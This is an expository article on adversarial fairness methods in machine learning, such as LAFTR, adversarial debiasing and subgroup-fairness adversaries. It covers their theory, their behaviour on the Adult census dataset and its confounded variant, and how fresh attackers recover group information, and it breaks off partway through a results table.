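# Fairness through adversarial learning, and how it fails when sensitive subgroups are confounded with labels

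## Sensitive subgroups, confounded labels and two methods that share the initials ARL

Adversarial fairness methods train two machine learning models against each other so that one of them, the classifier, treats groups of people more evenly in its predictions. The other model, the adversary, is trained to find a weakness in the classifier, such as a trace of each person's sex or a kind of person on whom the classifier often errs. Training then pushes the classifier to remove that weakness. These methods work poorly when group membership predicts the right answer in the training data but later stops predicting it or starts to predict the opposite.

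A common test case is Adult, a table of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It covers 48,842 people from a 1994 Census Bureau survey and has 14 columns, including age, education, occupation, race and sex. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the table, and built newer census datasets to replace it.

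The columns are the features. The label is the value to predict, which is 1 for an income above $50,000 and 0 otherwise. A classifier is any rule that guesses the label from the features. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1, then predict 1 if the score passes a threshold.

The ordinary way to train one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). From a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate scoring functions, ERM picks the function with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

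$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ contains one person's features, $y_i$ is that person's label, and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. Each person has weight $1/n$ in the average, so a small group has little effect on it. Training favors any feature that lowers the average, whatever that feature represents.

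Sex and race are sensitive attributes, traits on which a decision should not improperly depend. A subgroup is the set of people who share one combination of these attributes, such as Black women. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) divides the Adult dataset into four subgroups by sex and by whether a person is Black. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label. In Adult's training records, the base rate is 31% for non-Black men, 19% for Black men, 11% for non-Black women and 6% for Black women.

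When base rates differ between groups, plain accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. Ding and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression on Adult that was right for 85% of people overall and 92.7% of women. Men make up about two-thirds of the dataset, so its accuracy on them was roughly 81%. *FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool for detecting such disparities, reports that 89% of the women in Adult earn less than $50,000, against 70% of the men. Predicting an income below $50,000 for everyone would therefore be right for 89% of women and 70% of men. So although its accuracy seems to favour women, the classifier had learned much more about men, improving on that baseline by about eleven points for them and less than four for women.

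### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria that go beyond overall accuracy, and four of them matter for adversarial methods. In the formulas, $Y$ is the label, $\hat Y$ is the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, $R$ is its score, $A$ is the group, and $a$ and $b$ are any two groups.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$$

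Under demographic parity, a classifier that marks 20% of men as high earners must also mark 20% of women as high earners. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to this rule in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could choose qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and still satisfy the rule by accepting the same percentage of each. Second, a perfectly accurate classifier violates the rule whenever the groups' base rates differ. On the Adult dataset, such a classifier would mark 31% of non-Black men and 6% of Black women as high earners.

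Their alternative is equalized odds, which compares only people who have the same label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

With $y=1$ this equalises the true positive rate, the share of real high earners that the classifier finds. With $y=0$ it equalises the false positive rate, the share of everyone else that it wrongly marks as high earners. If the classifier finds 70% of high-earning men and wrongly marks 10% of the other men, both figures must hold for women too. A perfect classifier meets this criterion. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the textbook chapter *Classification* that the criterion treats the label as a measure of merit, and does no good where the label records an existing injustice.

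Group sufficiency turns the condition round. The same score must imply the same probability of the positive label in every group:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=b)\quad\text{for every score } r$$

Sufficiency requires that, among people with a score of 0.7, the same share of men and women earn over $50,000. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, measure departures from this with the sufficiency gap, $\mathbb E\big[\,|\mathbb E[Y\mid R]-\mathbb E[Y\mid R,A]|\,\big]$, the average amount by which learning a person's group would change the forecast once the score is known. They proved that ordinary training, without a fairness constraint, tends to close the gap. If $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's expected loss and $\mathcal L^*$ the loss of an ideal predictor that sees both the features and the group, then with squared loss the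 gap is at most $4\sqrt{\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*}$. An excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees a gap of no more than 0.04. An excess of 0.01 guarantees only 0.4, a weak bound, though in their experiments on Adult the scores still came fairly close to sufficiency. The result requires features that reveal the group well enough for the classifier to use that information, and it applies to new people from the same population as the training data.

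Max-min fairness drops the demand for equality. It asks for the classifier $h$, out of a set $H$, that does best by the group it serves worst:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\ \min_{s\in S}\ U_s(h)$$

The fairest classifier $h$ is the one that maximizes $\min_{s \in S} U_s(h)$, where $S$ is the set of groups and $U_s(h)$ is the classifier's performance on group $s$. A classifier that scores 0.88 on men and 0.84 on women therefore beats one that scores 0.83 on both. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition because in fields such as health care it makes little sense to close a gap by serving the better-off group worse. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the positive label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it.

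When base rates differ, no useful classifier can meet all of these demands. Barocas and colleagues prove that any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency then exclude each other, apart from degenerate cases such as a score that carries no information about the label or, for the last two, a score that is never wrong. The arithmetic is easy to see for equalized odds. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in every subgroup of Adult. The share of its positive predictions that turn out correct in a group with base rate $p$ is

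$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

which comes to 78% for non-Black men and 34% for Black women. The same "yes" means something quite different in the two subgroups, and that is what sufficiency forbids. Somebody has to choose which definition to honour, and the methods in this field differ in the choice they build in.

### How a subgroup becomes confounded with the label

A subgroup is confounded with the label when membership predicts the label in the training data through a correlation that need not hold elsewhere. (The word is used more loosely here than in causal inference, where a confounder is a common cause of two other things.) Some of these correlations exist in the population, as when American men earned more than women in 1994 and the survey recorded the difference. A data collector can accidentally strengthen such a correlation, for example by finding most of the high earners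 in an industry that employs few women. The definition of the label can also contribute. Ding and colleagues found that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so nearly nine in ten people in each of those groups fell below the threshold. When they rebuilt the table with exact incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, both the accuracy of a standard classifier and the size of its fairness violations changed substantially.

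Calling the correlation spurious is partly a moral judgement. Sex and income were linked in 1994, and a forecaster who cared only about that year's records would use the link. Creager and colleagues treat it as spurious because a classifier that relies on it treats people unequally across groups. The link may also weaken, which is a practical reason to call it spurious.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training only through an unstable correlation. ERM doesn't distinguish shortcuts from features with a lasting connection to the label, because both lower the average training loss.

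Deleting the sensitive column before training seldom makes a classifier fair, because other columns reveal the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings. For example, the feature list for the Adult dataset in *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) includes a "relationship" column, with values such as Husband and Wife. Weak clues also add up. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visiting Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One visit reveals little about a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose that each of a set of independent, normally distributed features has a mean that differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. A single feature then identifies a person's group 54% of the time, and a hundred together do so 84% of the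 time. A classifier that used the sex column before its deletion can rebuild much the same rule from the remaining columns.

Lahoti and colleagues measured how much information about race and sex remains in the Adult dataset after those two columns are removed. They trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the other columns and the income label, and it was right 90% of the time for race and 84% for sex. Always guessing "male" would be right only about two-thirds of the time, so the remaining data does contain information about sex. The result for race is much weaker evidence, because only about a tenth of the people in Adult are Black, and a model that never guessed "Black" would do about as well.

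So the shortcut usually survives the deletion, and it does its damage when the data change. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, put a number on the change. For two groups, coded $A=0$ and $A=1$, they measure the link between label and group by the ordinary correlation coefficient:

$$\rho=\frac{P(Y{=}1,A{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}0)-P(Y{=}1,A{=}0)\,P(Y{=}0,A{=}1)}{\sqrt{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)\,P(A{=}1)\,P(A{=}0)}}$$

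The value of $\rho$ is zero when the two groups have the same base rate and approaches 1 or −1 as group membership comes to determine the label. A correlation shift is any difference in $\rho$ between two datasets, usually the training data and the data the classifier is later used on.

A classifier can satisfy a fairness definition in training and violate it later when a group's base rate changes. The share of a group that gets a positive prediction equals its true positive rate times its base rate $p$, plus its false positive rate times $1-p$. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners in the training data, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 48% and a false positive rate of 8% for men, and of 74% and 14% for women. It predicts that 20% of each group are high earners, so demographic parity holds. If the base rate for women later rises to 30% and nothing else changes,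 the classifier gives positive predictions to 32% of women and still 20% of men. Sufficiency can also fail, because the share of actual high earners at any given score changes with the base rate. Equalized odds is more robust, because the true and false positive rates for women stay the same as long as high-earning women and other women each look the same in the data as before.

It is less clear how often this happens outside constructed examples. Ding and colleagues trained income classifiers on one US state and tested them on another, and found that accuracy and fairness measures could change in either direction. They were surprised to find that the fairness measures were steadier than accuracy over time. However, their data cover only 2014 to 2018, a short period for looking for changes in who earns what.

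### Adult-Confounded, a census table with the correlation reversed

Creager and colleagues resampled Adult to create an extreme case, Adult-Confounded, in which the link between subgroup and income is very strong in the training records and is reversed in the test records. The share of each subgroup with an income above $50,000 is as follows.

| Subgroup | Adult, training | Adult, testing | Adult-Confounded, training | Adult-Confounded, testing |
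|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Non-Black women | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Black men | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Black women | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Although there are four subgroups, the shortcut depends only on sex, because Black and non-Black people of the same sex have identical rates of earning over $50,000. Predicting that every man earns over $50,000 and no woman does is right for 94% of people in the training data and 6% in the test data. With men making up two-thirds of the records, the correlation between being male and earning over $50,000 is about 0.21 in the original table, 0.87 in the altered training records and −0.87 in the altered test records.

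The resampling also changes the proportion of high earners. They make up about 24% of Adult, but about 65% of the training records in Adult-Confounded and 35% of its test records. A classifier that predicted that nobody was a high earner would therefore be about 65% accurate on the test set, which is a useful baseline for judging other classifiers' accuracy on it.

A labour market is unlikely to change this way, and Creager and colleagues present the dataset as a worst-case audit. A low test score shows that a classifier relied on sex or on columns that act as proxies for it, but does not predict how the same classifier would do on next year's census.

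### Two methods with the same initials

Two quite different adversarial methods bear on this problem, and both go by the initials ARL.

ARL stands for adversarial representation learning in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019), *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) and *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021). An encoder converts each person's features into a new set of numbers, called the representation. An adversary tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail while keeping what is useful for predicting the label. The training data must include people's sensitive attributes, because the adversary's predictions are checked against them. When the method is used for fairness, it is called adversarial fair representation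 learning. Edwards and Storkey (2015) gave an early version in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*.

Lahoti and colleagues also use the initials ARL, for adversarially reweighted learning, in which the adversary sets the weight of each training example and puts more weight where the classifier errs. They designed it for organisations that are not allowed to collect race or sex. American regulators, for example, require lenders to lend fairly but mostly forbid them to ask applicants about either. The method needs no group labels and does not try to hide the group. It depends on redundant encodings, because the adversary can single out a badly served group only if the other columns and the label reveal who belongs to it.

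Results for one method do not automatically transfer to the other. If an encoder removed every trace of sex from the representation, a classifier that saw only that representation could not use the shortcut in Adult-Confounded. Reweighting leaves the shortcut in the data and changes only how heavily each mistake counts in training. Similarly, a proof that hiding the group must lower accuracy does not directly apply to reweighting, which does not hide the group. Creager and colleagues ran the reweighting method on Adult-Confounded, and from here on ARL refers only to that method.

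## Training a representation against an adversary that guesses the group

Adversarial fair representation learning trains at least three neural networks together: the encoder, the adversary, and a classifier that predicts the label from the representation. Some versions add a decoder that rebuilds the original features from the representation, which pushes the encoder to keep information that isn't needed to predict the label.

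### One training step

Training processes the data in small batches. LAFTR, the version that Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, uses batches of 64 people and, for the Adult census data, represents each person with eight numbers. For each person in the batch, the encoder computes the representation, the classifier estimates the probability that the person has a high income, and the adversary estimates the probability that the person is a man.

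The training program then computes a loss for each output. The label loss is the same kind of penalty as in ERM, and the group loss penalises the adversary in the same way for errors about the person's recorded sex. A decoder adds a reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original features and the rebuilt ones. The program adjusts the classifier, the adversary and the decoder so that each lowers its own loss. It adjusts the encoder to lower the label and reconstruction losses and to raise the group loss. One expression covers all of this:

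$$\min_{\text{Enc},\,\text{Clf},\,\text{Dec}}\ \max_{\text{Adv}}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}-\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{group}}$$

Because of the minus sign, the adversary increases the expression by predicting the group well, and the encoder decreases it by making the group hard to predict. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much label accuracy the encoder gives up to remove information about the group, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the reconstruction loss. At $\gamma=0$ the adversary has no influence on the encoder. Edwards and Storkey noted in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that if only the group loss counted, the encoder could defeat any adversary by giving everyone the same representation.

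Programmers carry out this minimax search in two ways. One is to alternate. The program holds the adversary fixed while it updates the other networks, then holds those fixed while it updates the adversary. The other is a gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* introduced in 2014 to make a network's features look alike across two collections of data. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) places the layer between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged. When the program works backwards through the networks to compute how each parameter affects the loss, the layer multiplies the adversary's signal by $-\lambda$. With encoder parameters $\theta$ and step size $\eta$, the encoder's update becomes

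$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{group}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

so $\lambda$ does the work of $\gamma$, and ordinary gradient descent can update every network at once. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the end point as a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its own parameters alone.

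Suppose the representation is a single number, $z$, and the adversary puts the probability that a person is a man at $\sigma(2z)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A man at $z=1$ gets a probability of 0.88. The slope of the group loss there is −0.24, so ordinary gradient descent would raise $z$ and make him easier to identify. With the gradient reversed, the encoder lowers $z$ instead. For a woman at $z=-1$, the slope is positive, so the encoder raises $z$. The two groups therefore move towards each other, except where the label loss pulls them apart.

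The same example shows why this training is unstable. If the man were at $z=3$, the adversary would give a 99.8% probability that he is male, but the slope would be only 0.005 in size, and the encoder would barely move him. At $z=-1$, where the adversary wrongly classifies him as a woman, the slope is 1.76 in size. So the encoder makes small changes when the adversary is informative and large ones when it is wrong. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, identifies this as a root cause of the instability. Edwards and Storkey had already seen the problem and tried pausing the adversary's updates when it was more than about 90% accurate and the encoder's when the adversary fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. Knobbout instead scales the signal by the share of errors the adversary avoids compared with always guessing the larger group.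 The factor is zero when the adversary does no better than that baseline. If two-thirds of a batch are men and the adversary is right 80% of the time, the factor is $(0.8-0.667)/(1-0.667)=0.4$.

### What a beaten adversary guarantees

Ideally, training ends with a representation $Z$ that gives the best adversary no information about the group $A$. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best adversary's average loss equals the conditional entropy $H(A\mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains once $Z$ is known. This loss is at most $H(A)$, the uncertainty without $Z$, and equals $H(A)$ only if $Z$ and $A$ are independent. In the Adult dataset, where two-thirds of the people are men, $H(A)$ is about 0.64 nats.

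Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, proved that if a representation $Z$ contains no information about the group, any algorithm that takes only $Z$ as input satisfies demographic parity. This is because processing $Z$ can't add information about the group. If demographic parity is the goal, a hospital or data broker could therefore share the representations without checking what others predict from them.

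Real training falls short of independence, so a guarantee that degrades gradually is more useful. Madras and colleagues score the adversary by the share of men it identifies correctly plus the share of women it identifies correctly, minus one. Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect adversary scores 1. They proved that

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{man})-P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{woman})\big|\ \le\ \max_{\text{Adv}}\Big[P(\text{Adv}=\text{man}\mid \text{man})+P(\text{Adv}=\text{woman}\mid \text{woman})-1\Big]$$

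for every classifier built on the representation. The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to 30% of men and 10% of women. An adversary could guess "man" whenever that classifier says yes. It would be right about 30% of men and 90% of women, and so would score 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, which is exactly the classifier's gap. The best adversary scores at least as much. If the best adversary scores only 0.05, no classifier can have a gap above 0.05.

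The bound applies to the best possible adversary, but the one used in training may be much weaker, leaving information about the group that a later model could find. Hiding the group completely must also reduce accuracy when base rates differ between groups.

The weight $\gamma$ is hard to choose. Knobbout points out that nobody knows in advance how the competing losses relate on a given dataset, that no value of the weight guarantees that the group is hidden to a given degree, and that a company can't easily justify the value to the people affected. Knobbout prefers to set a limit on the result, for example that a competent adversary must not correctly guess applicants' gender from their loan applications more than 60% of the time. Kairouz and colleagues instead limit how far the representation may depart from the original data, and hide the group as much as possible within that limit.

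### From fair clusters to neural adversaries

The aim of hiding the group is older than the adversary. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, looked for an encoding that preserved the data as well as possible while obscuring who belonged to the protected group. Their method places a set of prototypes, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, among the data and assigns each person to one of them at random, favouring nearby prototypes. A University of Toronto (2019) lecture gives the rule as

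$$P(Z=k\mid x)\propto \exp(-d(x,v_k))$$

where $d$ is a distance. Fairness requires men and women to have the same chance of landing on each prototype. A program can measure violations of that rule by counting, so it needs no adversary. But the representation can only record which cluster a person belongs to.

Edwards and Storkey replaced the clusters with a neural encoder. Because its output is too complex for counting, they used an adversary to detect the group. They compared the two methods on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on about 100,000 American hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient was Caucasian. For each method they tried 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data. They scored results by accuracy minus $t$ times the gap in positive predictions, for $t$ from 0 to 3. The adversarial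 method scored higher at every value of $t$ on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values on Adult, and up to about $t=2$ on the hospital data. On Adult, giving the adversary more weight relative to the label loss reduced the gap up to a point, after which more weight had little effect.

Madras and colleagues kept this architecture but changed how the adversary's errors count. Edwards and Storkey had averaged the logarithmic loss over everyone, so the larger group dominated. The newer method, LAFTR, averages the errors within each group first and then weights the groups equally. Madras and colleagues justify the change with a constructed case in which a minority makes up 5% of the people and the representation is a single bit, which is 1 for 40% of the minority and 3% of the majority. Most people with a 1 still belong to the majority, so an adversary trained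 with the logarithmic loss guesses "majority" for everybody, and the bit seems harmless judging by those guesses. Yet a classifier that accepted everyone with a 1 would have a gap of 37 points between the groups' acceptance rates, which LAFTR's adversary would detect. The example somewhat overstates the weakness of the older loss, because the encoder learns from the adversary's probabilities, which still differ. The adversary assigns a 3% probability of belonging to the minority to people with a 0 and 40% to people with a 1.

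### The adversary's inputs select the fairness notion

Training against an adversary that receives only the representation penalises any information about the group, which leads towards demographic parity. For equalized odds, LAFTR also gives the adversary the true label and averages its errors separately over the four combinations of group and label. Madras and colleagues proved that, with this objective, the best adversary's score bounds the sum of the between-group differences in false positive and false negative rates.

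Whether the adversary sees the label matters a great deal when the subgroup is confounded with the label. In the training records of Adult-Confounded, a person's income label alone is enough to guess their sex correctly 94% of the time. An adversary that sees only the representation can therefore guess sex well whenever the representation carries the label, and the encoder can prevent this only by discarding much of what the classifier needs. An adversary that is also given the label gains nothing from finding it in the representation, so it penalises only the traces of sex that remain among people with the same income label. However, it has to learn about high earners from a sample that is 97% men.

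*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) moved the adversary to the end of the network, where it receives only the classifier's output and, in some versions, the true label. In the ideal case, the designs give these results.

| What the adversary sees | What training enforces |
|---|---|
| The representation | Demographic parity for every classifier built on it |
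| The representation and the true label | Equalized odds for every classifier of that label built on it |
| The representation, for people with one label only | Equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, depending on the label |
| One classifier's output | Demographic parity for that classifier |
| One classifier's output and the true label | Equalized odds for that classifier |

An adversary that sees only the classifier's output is a weaker check than one that sees the representation. Madras and colleagues showed that an ideal adversary limited to the yes-or-no predictions, the groups and the labels amounts to adding the measured fairness gap to the loss as a penalty. That penalty gives no protection if somebody later trains a different classifier on the same representation.

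Zhang and colleagues also changed the update. Let $g_{\text{label}}$ and $g_{\text{group}}$ be the gradients of the label loss and group loss with respect to the classifier's parameters. The classifier moves against the direction

$$g_{\text{label}}-\operatorname{proj}_{g_{\text{group}}}g_{\text{label}}-\alpha\, g_{\text{group}}$$

The middle term removes the part of the label gradient that lies along the group gradient. Take $g_{\text{label}}=(3,1)$, $g_{\text{group}}=(1,0)$ and $\alpha=1$. Without the middle term, the direction is $(2,1)$, and a step against it lowers the group loss, which helps the adversary. With the term, the direction is $(-1,1)$, and a step against it raises the group loss, while the change in the second parameter, taken alone, still lowers the label loss.

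In a small synthetic test of their method, an ordinary model gave a proxy feature and the sensitive attribute weights of 0.7 each. With the adversary, the model gave the proxy a weight of 0.6 and the sensitive attribute a weight of −0.6. It used the attribute to cancel the proxy's information about the group, which it could not have done if the sensitive column had been deleted.

Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset against an adversary that saw its output and the true label. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal.

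| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Adversarial training gave high-earning women almost no benefit, since the classifier correctly identified 325 of the 590 in the test set before it and 327 after. The false negative rates for women and men converged because the classifier missed 222 more high-earning men. Equalized odds permits this, but it would be no real improvement under max-min fairness.

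Models trained for equalized odds often settled closer to demographic parity at first, until Zhang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ in proportion to the square root of the number of steps and shrank the step size during training. Their proof that the method reaches its target assumes that training converges and that the adversary's loss is convex-concave, which they acknowledge is not true for most neural networks.

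### The adversary's training data matter as much as its inputs

The adversary needs training data from people whose sensitive attribute is known, and there may be few of them. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave the adversary its own small dataset and varied its composition. They reasoned that if this dataset contains only high earners (people who earn over $50,000), the encoder learns to hide sex only within that group. Men and women who are high earners then have the same chance of a positive prediction, but the encoder may still use sex for everyone else. A dataset with both high and low earners leads towards demographic parity instead.

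They tested this on Adult with a gradient reversal layer and averaged ten runs of each design. Without an adversary, the classifier was 82.3% accurate, and the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 19.1 points. The share of correct predictions for men and women differed by 5.9 points among high earners and 10.8 points among low earners. As expected, the gap among high earners narrowed most when the adversary trained on data from high earners, and the gap among low earners narrowed most when it trained on data from low earners. Training it on data from both groups narrowed all three gaps.

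Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than training it on data with Adult's two-to-one ratio of men to women. Results also varied less from run to run, but accuracy fell further. Even an adversary dataset of 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect in most cases.

When group and label are confounded, training the adversary on mixed labels promotes demographic parity only if its dataset has the same correlation between group and label as the population. Suppose an engineer draws equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women from Adult-Confounded. The label doesn't predict sex in that sample, so the adversary no longer penalises a representation for encoding the label. The resulting criterion is closer to equalized odds but weaker, because a difference between men and women among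 high earners can cancel an opposite difference among low earners. Rebalancing the adversary's data can therefore change the fairness criterion even if the networks and loss stay the same.

### LAFTR on Adult and on new medical tasks

Madras and colleagues tested whether the choice of adversary matters. They trained encoders on Adult with adversaries for demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of a single error rate, across a range of values of $\gamma$. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its output without a fairness constraint. When the gap on a given fairness measure was small, the adversary designed for that measure tended to give the best accuracy. At larger gaps the ranking was inconsistent, which they attributed to unstable training.

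Madras and colleagues also ran a more ambitious test of whether a representation stays fair when somebody uses it for another task. They used the Heritage Health data, which contains insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. The original label was whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of dying in the next several years, was zero. They trained the encoder with a decoder and an equalized-odds adversary but no label classifier, because a representation fitted to one label would lose information that other tasks need. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on new patients to predict ten other labels, each for whether the patient had made a claim for a particular condition.

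They compared LAFTR with a classifier trained directly on the patient data and with representations from three other networks. The fairness gap is the difference in false positive rates between the age groups plus the difference in false negative rates. The figures below are averages of their published results over the ten conditions.

| Source of the classifier's input | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original patient data | 0.261 |
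| Ordinary network | 0.244 |
| Network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 |
| Network whose adversary saw only the prediction and label | 0.249 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten conditions and lost only marginally more accuracy than the other transferred representations. Madras and colleagues report an average improvement over the original data of about 20%, but the gaps they list for the individual conditions fall by about 40%. By either figure, only the adversary that was given the representation made much difference on other tasks. An adversary at the output improved fairness on the task it was trained on, but left the representation almost as unfair for other tasks as an ordinary network's.

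Kairouz and colleagues point out that a guarantee of equalized odds applies only to the label used in training, so the theory did not ensure that the gaps would shrink for ten other labels. Age may also have been easy to hide in this data. A new adversary could guess the age group from the ordinary network's representation only 78.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. LAFTR lowered the adversary's accuracy to 76.1%.

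### One adversary for thousands of subgroups

Early methods mostly dealt with one binary sensitive attribute. With several attributes, decisions can be fair for each attribute but unfair for combinations of them, a problem known as fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women as applicants, and approves all the Black men and white women but nobody else. Half of each sex and half of each race get loans, so an adversary that guesses only sex or only race from the decisions does no better than chance, even though no Black women or white men get loans. Giving each subgroup its own adversary quickly becomes impractical, since $q$ binary attributes create $2^q$ subgroups.

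Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, handle all the subgroups with a single adversary. Their method, DRAF, starts from a list of $M$ groups that includes each sex, each race and so on, every pair of attributes, and every full subgroup above a minimum size. Person $i$ gets a vector $c_i$ with a 1 for each group that includes the person and a −1 for each group that does not. As in the method of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary sees the classifier's score, $r_i$. It learns a function $g$ of the score and, at the same time, a set of weights $v$ on the groups. After some algebra, the quantity it tries to make large in absolute value is

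$$\frac{2\sum_i (v^\top c_i-\mu_v)\,g(r_i)}{\sum_i (v^\top c_i-\mu_v)^2}$$

where $\mu_v$ is the average of $v^\top c_i$. If $v$ puts all its weight on one group, the expression equals the average of $g$ inside the group minus its average outside. The adversary can therefore search for the worst-treated group by gradient steps on $v$, without testing the groups one at a time. In the experiments, $v$ did end up close to a single group. Training alternates as before, with the classifier lowering its label loss plus $\lambda$ times a transformed version of this quantity. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of subgroups from 16 to 16,384, the running time grew by only 27%.

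DRAF's advantage depends on how thinly the data are spread across subgroups. On Adult, with 16 subgroups by sex, race, age and marital status, DRAF did about as well as a simple penalty on each attribute and as GerryFair, a 2018 method that penalises the worst subgroup gap. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities and has 18 sensitive attributes. Those attributes allow 262,144 combinations, of which 1,180 occur, and all but five of these contain at most 1% of the records. DRAF beat the simple penalty on this dataset on fairness both to single attributes and to subgroups, and beat GerryFair on fairness to single attributes.

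Kim and colleagues also built an equalized-odds version of DRAF and compared it on Adult with FairICP, an adversarial method that Lai and Guan published in 2025. Both were 80.4% accurate, against 85.5% for an unconstrained classifier. The largest weighted subgroup gap in true positive rates was 0.0565 without a constraint, 0.0154 with FairICP and 0.0056 with DRAF. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult is right about 76% of the time, so both methods lost more than half of the unconstrained classifier's improvement over that baseline.

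These subgroup measures also multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the relevant people. A subgroup with 1% of the high earners can add at most 0.01 to the true positive measure, even if the classifier misses all of them. A small subgroup can therefore be treated very poorly even when the score is low. Kim and colleagues found that large subgroups stayed fair on new data, medium-sized ones did so only when the minimum subgroup size was set suitably, and small ones had no such assurance even when the minimum was low enough to include them. Their theory explains this by showing that the gap measured in training can differ from the true gap by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square root of the smallest listed group's size. With a few dozen people, the adversary may be correcting a gap that arose by chance in the sample.

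## What the adversary misses when group and label are correlated

If the adversary guesses people's groups no better than chance when training ends, this shows only that one network failed against one version of the encoder. Madras and colleagues' proof that a low adversary score limits later unfairness requires the best possible adversary to fail, which is much harder to establish. Researchers therefore freeze the finished encoder and train a new network, the attacker, to predict the group from the representation. If the attacker beats chance on data it didn't train on, the representation still contains group information that the adversary missed.

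### Fresh attackers against finished encoders

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this test on tweets. Their encoder, a recurrent network, read each tweet word by word and output 300 numbers. One task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, which they inferred from its emojis before deleting them. The other was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user.

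The sensitive attributes were race, gender and age. The race labels came from an earlier model that inferred them from location and wording, with African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. The gender and age labels came from the LinkedIn profiles of 436 users. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that the group did not predict the task label and a random guess at either would be right half the time.

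They trained the encoder with a gradient reversal layer. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new attacker with the same architecture, using the same training and test tweets, reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets that had not been used to train the encoder. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results.

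| Task and attribute | Network trained only to predict the attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
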